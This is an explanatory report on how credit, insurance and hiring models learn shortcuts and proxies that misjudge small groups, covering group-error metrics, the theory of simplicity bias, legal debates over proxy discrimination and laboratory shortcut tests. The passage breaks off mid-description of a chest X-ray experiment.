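# Shortcut learning, underrepresented groups and recourse in credit, insurance and hiring models

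## What the models decide, and what shortcuts and recourse are

Lenders, insurers and employers use statistical models to estimate whether a borrower will repay, what a driver's claims will cost, or whether a candidate is worth interviewing. A developer fits the model to records of past applicants and usually keeps the version with the lowest average error. The model can rely on a shortcut, which is a feature or rule that predicts well on the training data but fails for people or conditions where the underlying correlation does not hold. When those people are few, mistakes about them barely raise the average error. People who receive a wrong prediction then depend on whatever means exist to learn the reason and get a different decision. One is recourse, the ability to get a different decision from the model by changing things within one's control.

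### A loan, a policy and a job

An applicant for a personal loan states their income, employer and rent or mortgage payment, and the lender buys a credit file that lists accounts, balances, missed payments and the age of the oldest account. Some lenders add "alternative data" such as utility bills or the flow of money through a bank account. *Equalizing Credit Opportunity in Algorithms* (Kumar, Hines and Dickerson, 2022), a review of US lending law and fairness research, cites reports of more unusual inputs, including social-media profiles and how fast a user scrolls through the terms of service. The lender wants to know whether the applicant is creditworthy, but nobody can measure that directly, so the developer chooses a substitute for the model to predict, commonly default within a fixed period.

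The older type of credit model, the scorecard, usually uses logistic regression. Each characteristic adds or subtracts a fixed number of points, and the lender approves applicants who score above a cut-off. Gradient-boosted trees, a newer type, add up hundreds of small decision trees, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones, so a high card balance can count heavily against one applicant and hardly at all against another. After workshops with 13 European banks, Singh, Schupbach and colleagues (2025) reported in *AI's impact on banking* that tree-based models were the main type in credit scoring. None of the 13 banks let a model keep learning after deployment, so a shortcut present at launch stays until someone retrains the model. The banks aim for more human validation where the risk is higher, so an underwriter is more likely to look at a large or borderline application than at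 a small online one that falls well below the cut-off.

For a motor policy, the insurer asks about the driver's age, car, address, mileage and past claims. The model predicts the cost of claims over the policy year, often by multiplying the expected number of claims by the expected cost of each. Many insurers use a generalized linear model, which turns each characteristic into a multiplier on a base premium. For example, a hypothetical base premium of £400 with multipliers of 1.3 for the district and 0.9 for the car gives £468. Auto and home insurers report using machine learning to score risk and set these multipliers, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, an April 2026 overview from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), the body of US state insurance regulators. A driver whose risk the model overestimates is usually charged more rather than refused, and has little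 way of telling that the price is wrong, because most drivers make no claim in a given year anyway. Life insurers use age and medical history, and the model's output is an approval, a refusal or a risk class. Some of these models decide alone, while others only support an underwriter.

A job application includes a CV, answers to screening questions and sometimes a test or a recorded interview. The target is harder to choose in hiring than in credit or insurance, because no employer knows how the people it turned away would have performed. Developers often use a recruiter's past choices about whom to invite or hire, or a manager's later ratings. Some products are keyword filters or classifiers trained on such records. Others give the CV and the job description to a language model and ask for a score or a summary, in which case the model's general training shapes the judgment more than the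 employer's own records do. A recruiter normally makes the final choice from a ranked list, but may never read the application of a candidate ranked four-hundredth.

### How widely firms use them

Overall adoption figures are a poor guide to how widely banks use AI in decisions on individuals. According to ECB Banking Supervision, more than 85% of large European banks use AI in some form, but far fewer use it for credit scoring. Ten of the 13 workshop banks did, and ECB Banking Supervision reports that those ten were about 67% of all the large banks with such a system in production. That implies about 15 of the 110 banks in the 2024 data, or roughly one in seven. Even this estimate depends on the definition of AI. Singh and colleagues note that it remains unclear whether logistic regression counts as AI under the EU's AI Act, so a bank that scores every applicant with a conventional scorecard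 may report no AI use.

Surveys that include more small technology lenders report higher adoption. Garvey, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report*, found that 81% of financial firms were adopting AI at some level and 54% were applying it to credit risk modelling, apparently including pilots. For Britain, Jakubowski (2026), in *UK financial firms hold back on autonomous AI trading despite 86% adoption*, reports 86% adoption in the latest survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority. Such figures depend heavily on which firms are surveyed. The UK's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* compares about 75% in the regulators' 2024 survey with 21% in a government survey of finance and real-estate firms from early 2025.

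US insurance regulators surveyed each line of business separately. NAIC reports that 88% of motor insurers, 70% of home insurers, 58% of life insurers and 92% of health insurers used AI, planned to use it or only planned to explore it. The first three figures date from 2022 and 2023. The most recent survey, NAIC's *2025 Health Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) Survey Analysis* (2025), found that 84% of health insurers currently use AI or machine learning models. It included generalized linear models and the motor and home surveys did not, so the health figures do not compare well with the others. In Europe, nearly two-thirds of the 347 insurers in EIOPA's *Generative AI Market Survey* (2026) already use generative AI, though most are still at the proof-of-concept stage.

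There is no equally authoritative figure for hiring. No sector supervisor regularly collects reports from employers on their models. The available estimates come mostly from software vendors and personnel associations, and their samples and definitions vary widely.

About two-thirds of the firms that Garvey and colleagues surveyed do not monitor their AI for bias or arbitrary exclusion. Many firms also use AI systems they did not build. *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026) reports that 24% of respondents in the British regulators' survey claimed deep knowledge of the AI systems they buy, against 77% for systems they developed themselves. A firm that does not understand its model is less able to explain to applicants why it rejected them. These percentages cover every use of AI in finance, not just credit and insurance decisions.

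### Shortcuts and proxies

A protected attribute is a trait whose use in decisions is restricted by law. The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 covers race, colour, religion, national origin, sex and marital status, among others. A proxy is a permitted feature that carries information about a protected attribute, such as a postcode where neighbourhoods are segregated by race.

Proxies and shortcuts overlap but differ. A postcode that predicts default equally well among Black and white applicants is a proxy. It may lower approvals for one group, but it leads to no more mistakes about that group than about anyone else. An example of a shortcut is a hypothetical car insurance case that Kumar and colleagues take from the researcher Alice Xiang. In it, risky drivers who are not Asian tend to choose red cars because red looks flashy. Asian drivers choose red because it is a lucky colour, and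 those who do are no riskier than other Asian drivers. Driving a red car then predicts claims quite well across all customers, but the insurer overcharges Asian drivers of red cars.

Finding the proxies in a model is harder than the postcode example suggests. Economists at the Federal Reserve proposed testing for them by estimating the model within a single demographic group. If a characteristic predicts nothing there, it was only standing in for group membership. Kumar and colleagues argue that this test suits linear models, where a coefficient measures a variable's importance, but that researchers still disagree about how to measure importance in complex models. They also argue that variables that look harmless individually can reveal race in combination. The legal scholar Talia Gillis found that the variables in US mortgage data together predicted race better than the zip code did, so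 deleting the zip code removes less information about race than it seems to.

### A misleading feature, a biased label, too little data

A group is underrepresented when the training data contains few of its members, little information about each of them, or few known outcomes for them. The group need not be a protected one; examples include recent immigrants and people who have always paid cash. Underrepresentation is one of several reasons a model can be wrong about a group, and discussions of "biased data" often conflate it with two others that need different fixes.

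The red car is a misleading feature because it means different things for different people, even though the claims records are accurate. A scorecard cannot represent this because it must give "red" the same number of points for everybody. A more flexible model could, provided another input distinguishes the drivers and there are enough of them to learn from.

A biased label is a fault in the outcome that the model learns to predict. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a hiring model trained to predict performance reviews by a manager prejudiced against women. More data does not help, and a more flexible model may make things worse, because it can pick up gender from combinations of words in a CV and reproduce the prejudice more exactly. Testing the model against the manager's reviews will not reveal the fault, because its predictions for women will match those reviews.

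When a model has too little data about a group, it has weak grounds for telling one member from another, even if the inputs and labels are correct. People who have never borrowed are missing from loan records, and people with a thin file (a credit record with few accounts or few years of history) are present but barely described. More records help only if they cover these people. *A Foundational Study of Algorithmic Bias* (Ruzicka, Gomez and colleagues, 2025), a paper for American actuaries, cites the *Literary Digest* poll of 1936. The poll drew on subscriber lists and telephone directories and gave Alf Landon 57% of the vote, but Roosevelt won with 62%.

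Irene Chen and colleagues showed, in a result which Kumar and colleagues summarise, that the expected gap in error between two groups is the sum of differences in bias, variance and noise. Bias in this technical sense is error from a model too rigid to fit both groups, as in the red car example. Variance is error that depends on which examples happened to be in the sample, and it grows as a group's sample shrinks. Noise is what remains unpredictable given the available inputs. Reducing it for people with thin files would take more information about each person rather than data on more people. The decomposition takes the labels as given, so it cannot be used to detect biased labels.

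In practice the faults make each other worse. An insurer's tree-based model might learn the exception about red cars from data on ten thousand Asian drivers, but probably not from data on forty. Whether to blame the feature or the shortage of data is then partly a matter of taste, and much of the disagreement in this field is about such cases.

### Measuring error by group

If a model is wrong about 5% of 900 majority applicants and 25% of 100 minority applicants, it makes 45 + 25 = 70 mistakes, an overall error rate of 7%. Its worst-group error, the error rate in the group for which it does worst, is 25%. Researchers usually count wrongful refusals and bad loans separately, because refusing someone who would have repaid mainly hurts the applicant, while lending to someone who will default hurts both the borrower and the lender.

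AUC measures how well a model ranks people, not its yes-or-no decisions. It is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen borrower who defaulted a higher risk score than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid, with ties counting half. Guessing yields 0.5 and perfect ranking yields 1. An AUC pooled across groups can be very misleading. For example, if two groups of equal size have default rates of 10% and 30%, a model that scores people only by their group's default rate has an AUC of 0.5 within each group but about 0.66 across both.

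The four-fifths rule, which comes from US employment law, considers only outcomes and says a group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's. If an employer invites 60 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women, the ratio is 0.70 and the process fails. A model can pass the rule and still make many more errors in one group than in another. Suppose half the applicants in each of two groups of 100 are qualified, and a model selects 50 from each group. In one group, 45 of the 50 selected are qualified. In the other, only 25 are, which is what random selection would produce on average. The ratio is 1.0, but the model has rejected 10% of the qualified applicants in the first group and 50% in the second. Kumar and colleagues observe that in credit cases US courts generally expect a comparison of qualified applicants, which would reveal this difference.

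No single number can measure whether a model is fair to different groups, because reasonable standards of fairness conflict. One standard is that a given score should mean the same risk of default in every group. Another is that creditworthy people should have the same chance of refusal whatever their group. When default rates differ between groups and prediction is imperfect, a model generally cannot meet both.

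Lenders also have gaps in their data. They learn outcomes only for the people they accept, a problem called selective labels, so they never see which refusals were wrong. Many try to infer how rejected applicants would have behaved, but the results depend on the method. For loans other than mortgages, US rules as of 2022 barred lenders from asking applicants about race or sex except for voluntary self-testing, which few lenders did.

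The law distinguishes disparate treatment, which means treating people differently on a prohibited basis, from disparate impact, which means that a neutral rule disproportionately burdens a protected group. Under some statutes, disparate impact is unlawful unless the firm can justify the rule and no less discriminatory alternative would serve. Ruzicka and colleagues note that regulators have not applied disparate impact to American insurance.

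### Explanation, correction, recourse and appeal

Suppose a lender refuses a woman who has 14 months of credit history and owes 80% of her card limit. An explanation tells her why, but changes nothing by itself. In the United States, the lender must send her an adverse action notice, which states the reasons for a refusal or worse terms. An explanation can also be counterfactual, meaning that it names the changed inputs that would have produced a different decision, such as "with a balance below 40% of your limit, you would have qualified."

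If the applicant's file lists a debt that belongs to somebody else, she can ask for a correction, and the same model runs again on accurate data. If the file is accurate, she may still have recourse, for example by paying down her credit card and reapplying. But her credit history will lengthen only with time. Researchers call a prediction fixed when no action open to the applicant could change the outcome. An appeal is a request for reconsideration by someone with the authority to reverse the decision. She might show an underwriter six years of rent receipts that the model never took in, and ask for a different judgment even though her circumstances haven't changed.

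These remedies suit different faults. Correction does not help the Asian driver with the red car, because the car is red. He has recourse in the strict sense, because he can sell it and buy a grey one, at some expense, and his premium will fall although he drives exactly as before. To argue that the rule is wrong about him, he must appeal, and the person who hears the appeal must be allowed to depart from the model's price.

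## Theory: why training favours proxies and sacrifices small groups

The driver with the red car pays too much because the model applies a single rule to everyone. Training that minimises average error can produce such a rule even when a better one for his group could be learned from the data, mostly because a small group's errors add little to the average.

Average-error training, or empirical risk minimisation, picks the model with the lowest mean error over all training examples. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Samples Speak*, write it as minimising (1/n) × Σ loss, where the sum runs over the n examples. Nothing in the formula refers to groups, but sorting the examples by group turns it into

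average error = Σ (group's share of the data) × (error rate within the group).

A group that makes up 2% of the data can add at most two percentage points to the average error rate, even if the model is wrong about every member.

### An employment record that works for most people

To illustrate the trade-off with invented figures, suppose a lender has records on 10,000 past applicants, 1,000 of whom belong to a minority, and half of each group repaid. An unbroken employment record predicts repayment correctly for 95% of the majority but only 60% of the minority, perhaps because many minority applicants do seasonal work and pay their bills between jobs. The pattern of money moving through an applicant's bank account predicts repayment correctly for 85% of each group, but it is harder to learn because it combines many inputs.

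| Rule | Wrong about majority (of 9,000) | Wrong about minority (of 1,000) | Total wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employment record for everyone | 450 | 400 | 850 | 91.5% |
| Cash flow for everyone | 1,350 | 150 | 1,500 | 85% |
| Employment record for the majority, cash flow for the minority | 450 | 150 | 600 | 94% |

A developer who has to choose one rule for everyone, and compares average accuracy, keeps the employment record. The model then misjudges 40% of the minority when it could have misjudged 15%. The shortcut wins as long as

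(majority share) × (majority's gain from it) > (minority share) × (minority's loss from it).

The majority gains 10 points of accuracy and the minority loses 25, so the break-even minority share is 10/(10 + 25), or about 28.6%.

Giving the model both features does not help the minority. If the features' errors are independent, their predictions conflict for roughly 2,100 applicants, and the employment record is correct for about 1,370 of them. A model that cannot tell the groups apart therefore makes the fewest errors by following the employment record whenever the two conflict.

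More data of the same kind does not help either. The break-even point depends on the minority's share, so even with ten million applicants the model still favours the employment record. The number of minority applicants matters only for learning a separate rule. In a sample of ten minority applicants, there is about a 15% chance that the employment record looks at least as accurate as cash flow, and in a sample of a hundred the chance is negligible. A real model needs many more than a hundred, because it has to find the exception among hundreds of candidate patterns.

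All of this applies to scorecards as well as neural networks. However, the 94% rule, like the exception for red cars, cannot be written as a scorecard unless the developer adds terms that let a feature's points vary with group membership or with something that correlates with it. A developer who minimised worst-group error would choose cash flow for everyone and accept 650 more mistakes overall. Training methods designed to protect small groups try to reduce the number of extra mistakes.

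### Features that are easy to learn

In the lending example, training favours the shortcut because it is more accurate on average. Neural networks sometimes keep a shortcut even when it is less accurate. The usual explanation is their inductive bias, which is a learning method's tendency to prefer some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. In 2020 Shah and colleagues traced shortcut learning to a bias towards simplicity. As *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026) summarises their argument, networks converge on the simplest function consistent with the training data, and where a spurious correlation exists, that function is the shortcut.

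Researchers do not agree on what "simple" means. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) collects several definitions from earlier work, including functions that vary slowly with the input, features that can be extracted with a linear rule before training starts, and functions with a short description. A credit feature could be simple by one definition and complicated by another. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) says that shortcuts have no agreed formal definition either, and that any definition has to compare one feature with another. For example, the employment record looks like a shortcut partly because cash flow works so much better for the minority.

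Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, made the idea measurable by separating a feature's predictivity (how reliably it indicates the label) from its availability (how easily a model can extract it from the inputs). They generated artificial data with a core feature that was right 90% of the time and a shortcut that was no more reliable. They then made the shortcut more available, for instance by increasing its scale. Some reliance on the shortcut is sensible when it carries information, so they counted only reliance beyond that of a statistically optimal classifier as bias.

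When Hermann and colleagues scaled the shortcut up 64 times, networks relied on it too heavily even though it was right only 85% of the time. The bias grew as they added layers. Linear models showed little of it, but a single hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce it. They also proved that the bias is absent in linear networks and present in networks of ReLU units, which pass on positive signals and block negative ones. The proof covers very wide two-layer networks and relies on approximations, one of which treats the data as tightly clustered.

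In the lending example, when the minority share is 35%, the employment record is right for 82.75% of applicants, and cash flow is the better predictor. A neural network might still rely on the employment record, because one field on an application form is far more available than a pattern spread over months of transactions. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports that a shortcut's availability rose with its correlation with the true label. If that holds generally, a smaller minority makes a shortcut both more accurate on average and easier to learn.

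Linear models are not entirely immune. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) gives a condition under which a linear model follows the shortcut when gradient descent, a method that adjusts the weights in small steps, trains it:

s × (2α − 1) > c.

Here s and c are the strengths of the shortcut and the core feature in the input, and α is the share of examples on which the shortcut agrees with the label. If the shortcut fails for 10% of examples, α is 0.9, and the shortcut must be more than 1.25 times as strong as the core feature. In experiments on artificial data, behaviour changed at about that point.

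This probably matters little for an ordinary scorecard. Logistic regression normally has a single best set of weights, and the software reaches it whatever path it takes, unless the developer stops it early. But many developers penalise large weights, which can favour features with a large scale. *Epistemic Regret Minimization* cites Bombari and Mondelli (2025), who found that such penalties interact with simplicity bias in complicated ways in high-dimensional regression.

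### What gradient descent learns first

*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) proves that in one artificial setting, a network trained with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) learns the shortcut first and then barely learns the true relation. SGD repeatedly draws a batch of examples and slightly adjusts every weight in the direction that reduces the error on that batch.

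In this setting, the true label depends on whether two yes-or-no inputs match. In lending, the equivalent would be if seasonal workers repaid loans with seasonal instalments, salaried workers repaid loans with monthly instalments, and everyone else defaulted. Neither income type nor schedule type would predict repayment on its own. A third input, the shortcut, agrees with the label for the majority and contradicts it for the minority, and all other inputs are noise.

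Early in training, the network's weights on the shortcut grow exponentially, and it soon classifies majority examples correctly by a wide margin. Examples with such wide margins contribute almost nothing to further updates, so learning slows while the weights on the true relation are still small. As the number of inputs grows, accuracy tends to 100% for the majority and 0% for the minority. This happens even when the training set has roughly as many examples as the network would need to learn the true relation if there were no shortcut.

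The zero follows from the construction, because the shortcut is always wrong about the minority. The employment record, by contrast, is right about 60% of them. More seriously, the theorem requires the minority's share to shrink towards zero as the number of inputs grows. LaBonte and Muthukumar have only preliminary evidence for a constant share, but it is more encouraging. It suggests that the network can eventually learn the true relation, although it does not forget the shortcut. The theorem also assumes noiseless labels and fresh examples at every step, while a lender has a fixed set of noisy records. So although the theorem is good evidence that the mechanism exists, it is only weak evidence about how much harm this does in a credit model.

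### Large models and difficult groups

An overparameterised model has more adjustable weights than it needs to fit every training example. Sagawa and colleagues found in 2020 that this extra capacity can make a model worse at learning a minority's exceptions. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (Bell and Sagun, 2022) summarises their work as showing that increasing a model's size pushed it further towards a spurious feature when that feature carried more signal than the intended one.

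Memorisation is a likely reason. A very large model can reach zero training error by following one feature and memorising the exceptions. In the lending example, the employment record leaves 850 exceptions, while cash flow leaves 1,500. Memorising past applicants does little to help the model judge new ones. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) reports this pattern in image classifiers, which often fitted the minority's training examples perfectly but in several cases had below 10% accuracy on new images from the worst-off group. A lender who compared error rates by group only on the training data could miss this problem.

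Equal group sizes do not guarantee equal accuracy, because one group may be harder to learn. Bell and Sagun measure the gap in test accuracy between two equally large groups, first with a separate model for each group and then with one model trained on both. Their amplification factor is the joint model's gap divided by the separate models' gap. If separate models reach 90% and 80%, and a joint model reaches 91% and 76%, the gap grows from 10 points to 15 and the factor is 1.5.

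One experiment trained a single network on an easy image task, telling flowers from aquatic mammals, and a hard one, telling medium-sized mammals from carnivores. The network eventually classified every training image in both groups correctly, but its test accuracy stayed lower on the hard group, and the gap was wider than expected from the results of separate models. The paper also reports wider gaps than expected between racial groups when a model guesses age from photographs of faces, and between household income quartiles when a model classifies objects.

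People with thin files could well be a difficult group in this sense, and adding more of them to the training data might help less than a lender hopes. But these experiments used images, and Bell and Sagun found that difficulty depends heavily on the model. A simple measure of how far apart two classes lay in the data explained less than 6% of the variation in one network's accuracy. A lender would have to train its own model to find out which applicants are difficult for that model.

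### Do the results apply to boosted trees?

None of these theorems covers trees, but we can make some guesses from how an algorithm grows one. At each step it splits the data on whichever input most reduces the error. Rescaling an input leaves the possible splits unchanged, so the effect of scale that Hermann and colleagues found should not carry over to trees. The difficulty with matching inputs probably does carry over, because neither type of income nor type of schedule reduces the error alone. The algorithm will therefore split on an available shortcut first, though later splits may still find the true relation. Developers also tend to set a minimum number of examples for each final branch to stop the tree from memorising, so a minority of 40 cannot have its own branch if the minimum is 50.

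An experiment could replace these guesses with measurements. *Causal Pre-training Under the Fairness Lens* (2026) describes a suitable one, which adds an artificial input that tracks the label in the training data, reverses the correlation in the test data, and measures how far accuracy and fairness deteriorate. The model under test is TabPFN, a neural network pretrained for tabular data, but the procedure would work equally well on a boosted-tree credit model.

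### Deleting the protected attribute

The rule that reached 94% requires data on who belongs to the minority. Lenders commonly delete the protected attribute instead, on the theory that a model cannot discriminate on information it does not have. Prince and Schwarcz (2020), in *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data*, connect the effect of this deletion to the statistical problem of omitted-variable bias. When a developer removes a predictive variable, correlated variables take over part of its weight.

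Suppose the risk of default is 15% for people with a protected trait and 5% for people without it, regardless of where they live. In one district 70% of borrowers have the trait, and elsewhere 20% do. A model that includes the trait gives the district no weight. A model that omits the trait estimates a risk of 0.7 × 15% + 0.3 × 5% = 12% in the district and 0.2 × 15% + 0.8 × 5% = 7% elsewhere. Living in the district now adds five percentage points to the estimate, which is the trait's 10-point effect multiplied by the 0.5 difference in its frequency.

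The deletion also creates new errors in individual risk estimates. A borrower in the district who lacks the trait appears to have a 12% risk when the true figure is 5%. Someone who has the trait but lives elsewhere appears to have a 7% risk instead of 15%.

How much weight a model shifts to proxies, and whether that shift continues as data improves, depends on why the trait predicts the outcome. Prince and Schwarcz call proxying "virtually inevitable" only where the trait carries information that no permitted variable captures more directly. Their clearest example is the gene for Huntington's disease. Because the gene causes the disease, a life insurer's model without the genetic test result will use proxies such as family history or visits to a support group's website.

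Sex predicts motor insurance claims partly because young women tend to drive more carefully than young men, and insurers have lacked a good measure of how carefully people drive. Data from devices that record sudden braking may make sex, and proxies for it, less useful. Similarly, if a job requires height, a hiring model without height data may use a proxy for sex, but adding applicants' heights makes that proxy unnecessary. Better data can therefore reduce some proxying, but if a trait directly causes the outcome, better data only improves its proxies.

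The omitted-variable formula is exact for linear regression and a fair guide to scorecards. Gillis demonstrated the effect for trees in *The Input Fallacy* (2022). She took mortgage applications from Boston, simulated which loans would default, and trained a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, without the race variable. Predicted risk was still higher for minority applicants than for white applicants. When she also removed the ten variables most correlated with race, the gap between the groups' median predictions narrowed but persisted. Part of the narrowing arose because a model with fewer variables makes less varied predictions for all borrowers. The defaults were simulated from lenders' past refusals, so the experiment shows that the effect occurs in realistic data but does not measure its size in a real loan book.

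Gillis could also recover other deleted traits from the variables that remained. Her model distinguished applicants above the median age from those below it with an AUC of 0.84, and predicted marital status with an AUC of 0.9. This information is therefore available to a credit model, but whether a model trained to predict default would use it depends on how much the trait helps to predict default.

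Gillis argues that removing race from a model can also hurt minority borrowers, because the model must then give each characteristic the same weight for everyone. When most of the training data describes white borrowers, that weight fits them best. In her simulation, ability is equally common in all groups, but discrimination keeps minority students out of college, so college attendance is a poorer measure of ability for minority borrowers. A regression that excludes race overstates their risk, and one that includes race brings the two groups' predictions much closer together.

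Including the attribute does not always narrow the gap. In the district example, it would raise the estimates for people with the trait. Gillis concludes that the effect is hard to predict, and adds that it is unclear whether US law lets a lender use a protected attribute even to reduce a disparity.

### When is a correlated feature a wrongful proxy?

Almost every credit input correlates with some protected attribute, so correlation alone cannot make a feature objectionable. Tschantz (2022), in *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, broke the competing definitions into elements, including whether the feature could reveal the trait, whether the model uses the feature, whether the decisions correlate with the trait, and whether the correlation is the reason for the use. Even the simplest of these is ambiguous, because a feature may correlate strongly with race in Atlanta but not at all across Georgia.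 Tschantz concluded that the term covers a cluster of related concerns and has no single clear definition.

For Prince and Schwarcz, a feature that disproportionately harms a protected group is a proxy if it is useful at least partly because of its connection with the protected trait. Their statistical test is to add the trait to the model and check how much predictive power the feature keeps. They imagine a life insurer that charges more to members of a Facebook group seeking better access for African Americans to tests for cancer-related gene variants. Membership would probably stop predicting claims in a model that included genetic risk, so it is a proxy for genetic information. It would probably predict claims just as well in a model that included race, so by this test it is not a proxy for race, even if Black customers pay most of the extra premiums.

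In the draft article *Why The Proxy Problem Is So Hard*, Hellman (2025) objects that the test does not count zip code, the most familiar example, as a proxy for race. A zip code would still predict repayment after the lender controlled for race, because it also tracks income and wealth. Her objection holds if a proxy's predictive power must come only from the trait, which is how she reads the test. But Prince and Schwarcz wrote "at least in part", so a zip code that loses some of its weight when race enters the model is partly a proxy. This looser version is too broad, however, because a great many ordinary credit variables would also lose some weight.

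Other accounts define a proxy by history or intention. The philosopher Gabrielle Johnson, whose view Hellman describes, holds that a feature is a proxy when past discrimination explains why it picks out the people it does. That covers zip codes in segregated cities but does not easily fit the Facebook group, whose members share a genetic risk whether or not anyone ever discriminated against them. In US constitutional law, the test is intention. In 1979 the Supreme Court upheld a preference for veterans in Massachusetts civil service jobs because the legislature had not adopted it in order to exclude women, although women were excluded from most military posts and nearly 98% of veterans were men. By that standard, a machine-learning model almost never uses a proxy unless a person designs it to.

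Hellman thinks all these accounts describe real uses of the word "proxy", and that the useful question is when the law should treat a feature like the protected trait. Her answer depends on why the law protects the trait. In her view, decisions based on race or sex are especially likely to demean people, so a feature is a wrongful proxy if using it conveys a similarly demeaning message. Marking down graduates of Wellesley, a women's college, meets that standard. Using zip codes plausibly does too, because of the history of refusing loans in Black neighbourhoods, but she considers it a closer case.

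Her test suits features with a recognisable social meaning, but it is much harder to apply to a random forest's combination of forty mortgage variables, which has no such meaning. The philosopher Lily Hu argues that some of the correlations a model finds are part of what it means socially to be Black, so a decision based on them is already a decision based on race. Hellman replies that whether a feature is a proxy for race or part of it often makes no practical difference, because the law should treat a wrongful proxy and the trait itself in the same way.

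Lenders and insurers can reasonably argue that a feature is legitimate if it predicts the outcome. Gillis criticises algorithmic pricing but partly supports this argument. Even a zip code contains information about default that has nothing to do with race, such as movements in local house prices. Removing every input correlated with race would make predictions less accurate, and lenders that cannot tell which members of a disadvantaged group are likely to repay may refuse most of them. Gillis would rather have regulators test a model's outcomes than list forbidden inputs.

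The defence can protect a feature that predicts well on average but badly for the people it harms. The employment record in the example is right for 60% of minority applicants, which is better than guessing, so it keeps predictive power after the lender controls for group membership. It would pass the strict version of Prince and Schwarcz's test, and nobody chose it in order to exclude anyone, but the model still misjudges 400 of the 1,000 minority applicants. To justify using the record on them, a lender should have to show that nothing else available predicts their repayment better. The lender in this example could not, because cash flow predicts it better.

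## Laboratory tests of shortcuts and of training methods meant to prevent them

Showing that a real credit model relies on a shortcut is hard, because nobody knows in advance which of its features will fail, or for whom. Experimenters avoid this problem by planting a shortcut themselves. They then know which examples the shortcut makes misleading, and can measure how much harm it does and whether a different training method reduces that harm.

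### Planting a shortcut and breaking it

In a standard test called Waterbirds, a model has to tell waterbirds from landbirds. *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness* (Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes training images in which 95% of waterbirds appear against water and 95% of landbirds against land. Two kinds of bird and two backgrounds make four groups, and the experimenter measures accuracy in each. A model that used only the background would have an average accuracy of 95% on images like those it trained on, but its worst-group accuracy would be zero because it would misclassify every waterbird on land.

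The *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* used a stronger shortcut and much less data. In its most imbalanced versions, the shortcut agreed with the label for 98% of each class, and the training set had only eight images from each minority group. The simplest task was judging whether a small square was dark or bright, with the brightness of the background as the shortcut. The trained network correctly classified 97.5% of the validation images, which had the same correlation as the training set. On a test set with equal numbers from all four groups, it scored 51.1% overall and 1.8% in the worst group. It had learned to judge the background, so it was almost always right about the majority groups and almost always wrong about the minority ones.

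The damage was smaller when the shortcut was harder to see. Worst-group accuracy was 38.2% when the task was to recognise blond hair and the shortcut was gender. A dataset of ovarian follicle images contained a shortcut that nobody had planted. Mature follicles tend to be large, but size is not a valid sign of maturity. The correlation held for roughly 80% of the images, which is probably closer to what a lender would encounter than 98%. Overall accuracy on this dataset was 84.5%, and worst-group accuracy was 48.1%.

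These results show that a network can have high average accuracy while misclassifying almost all of a small group. They don't measure how often credit or hiring models do this, because the experimenter chose the strength of the shortcut and the size of the groups. The networks also learned from raw pixels, while most lenders use tree-based models or scorecards with inputs prepared by people. The correct labels were known in the experiments, whereas defaults are partly unpredictable and hiring labels may be biased. A lender also couldn't assemble the kind of balanced test set that exposed the problem, because it doesn't know whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

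### Planted shortcuts in tabular data

*Causal Pre-training Under the Fairness Lens* used data closer to lending. It tested TabPFN and several ordinary models on tables describing heart patients, bank customers, law students and working adults. It added a feature that, in the training data, averaged 1 for people with the positive outcome and 0 for everyone else. Because of random noise, the feature alone would classify only about 84% of people correctly if the two outcomes were equally common. In the test data, its average for people with the positive outcome was −1, so a model that relied entirely on the feature would miss nearly all of them.

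On the heart data, TabPFN still classified 87% of patients correctly after the reversal, compared with 68% for a random forest and 49% for logistic regression. On the income data, all the models scored between 74% and 77%. But on the law school data, TabPFN's accuracy fell to 21%, while the random forest's fell only to 56%. The paper describes TabPFN as robust to spurious correlations, which fits the heart data but not the law school data.

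Some of this variation comes from the design of the test. The reversal changes the added feature only for positive cases, so its effect on accuracy depends on how common they are. A model that misses every positive case can still score 90% if 10% of people have the positive outcome, but at most 10% if 90% do. Comparing models within a dataset is therefore more reliable than comparing them across datasets, and the within-dataset comparisons give conflicting results on whether TabPFN or the random forest is safer.

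The same study tested the other main suspected cause, people missing from the training data. It removed 70% of certain subgroups, such as women who worked long hours or minority students with high admission-test scores. It then compared models trained on 500 of the remaining people with models trained on 500 people from the complete data. On the income data, the removal cut TabPFN's accuracy from 86% to 81%. Among people with the same true outcome, the gap between groups in how often the model predicted a positive result grew from 29 to 34 percentage points with TabPFN, and from 25 to 37 with logistic regression.

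On the law and bank data, though, the gap narrowed for every model after members of the disadvantaged group were removed. The paper concludes that TabPFN's pretraining helps against misleading features but does little when group members are missing from the data. This is plausible because pretraining on artificial tables cannot supply facts about absent women or minority students. But it is hard to interpret a gap that narrows after such a removal, and with only 500 training examples, much of the change may be noise.

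### Is the shortcut responsible for the gap?

A model can make more errors for older people and encode age in its internal layers without using age as a shortcut. In *Detecting Shortcut Learning for Fair Medical AI using Shortcut Testing*, Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2022) test for shortcuts by deliberately varying how strongly a model encodes an attribute and checking whether the gap between groups changes with it.

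The researchers began with a network that detects fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays and gave it a second task, predicting the patient's age. Training on the age task makes the layers shared by both tasks keep more information about age, while reversing the sign of that task's training signal makes them discard it. The researchers trained 125 models, five at each of 25 settings. For each model, they measured how accurately a simple predictor could recover age from the shared layers and how much the model's error rates varied with age.

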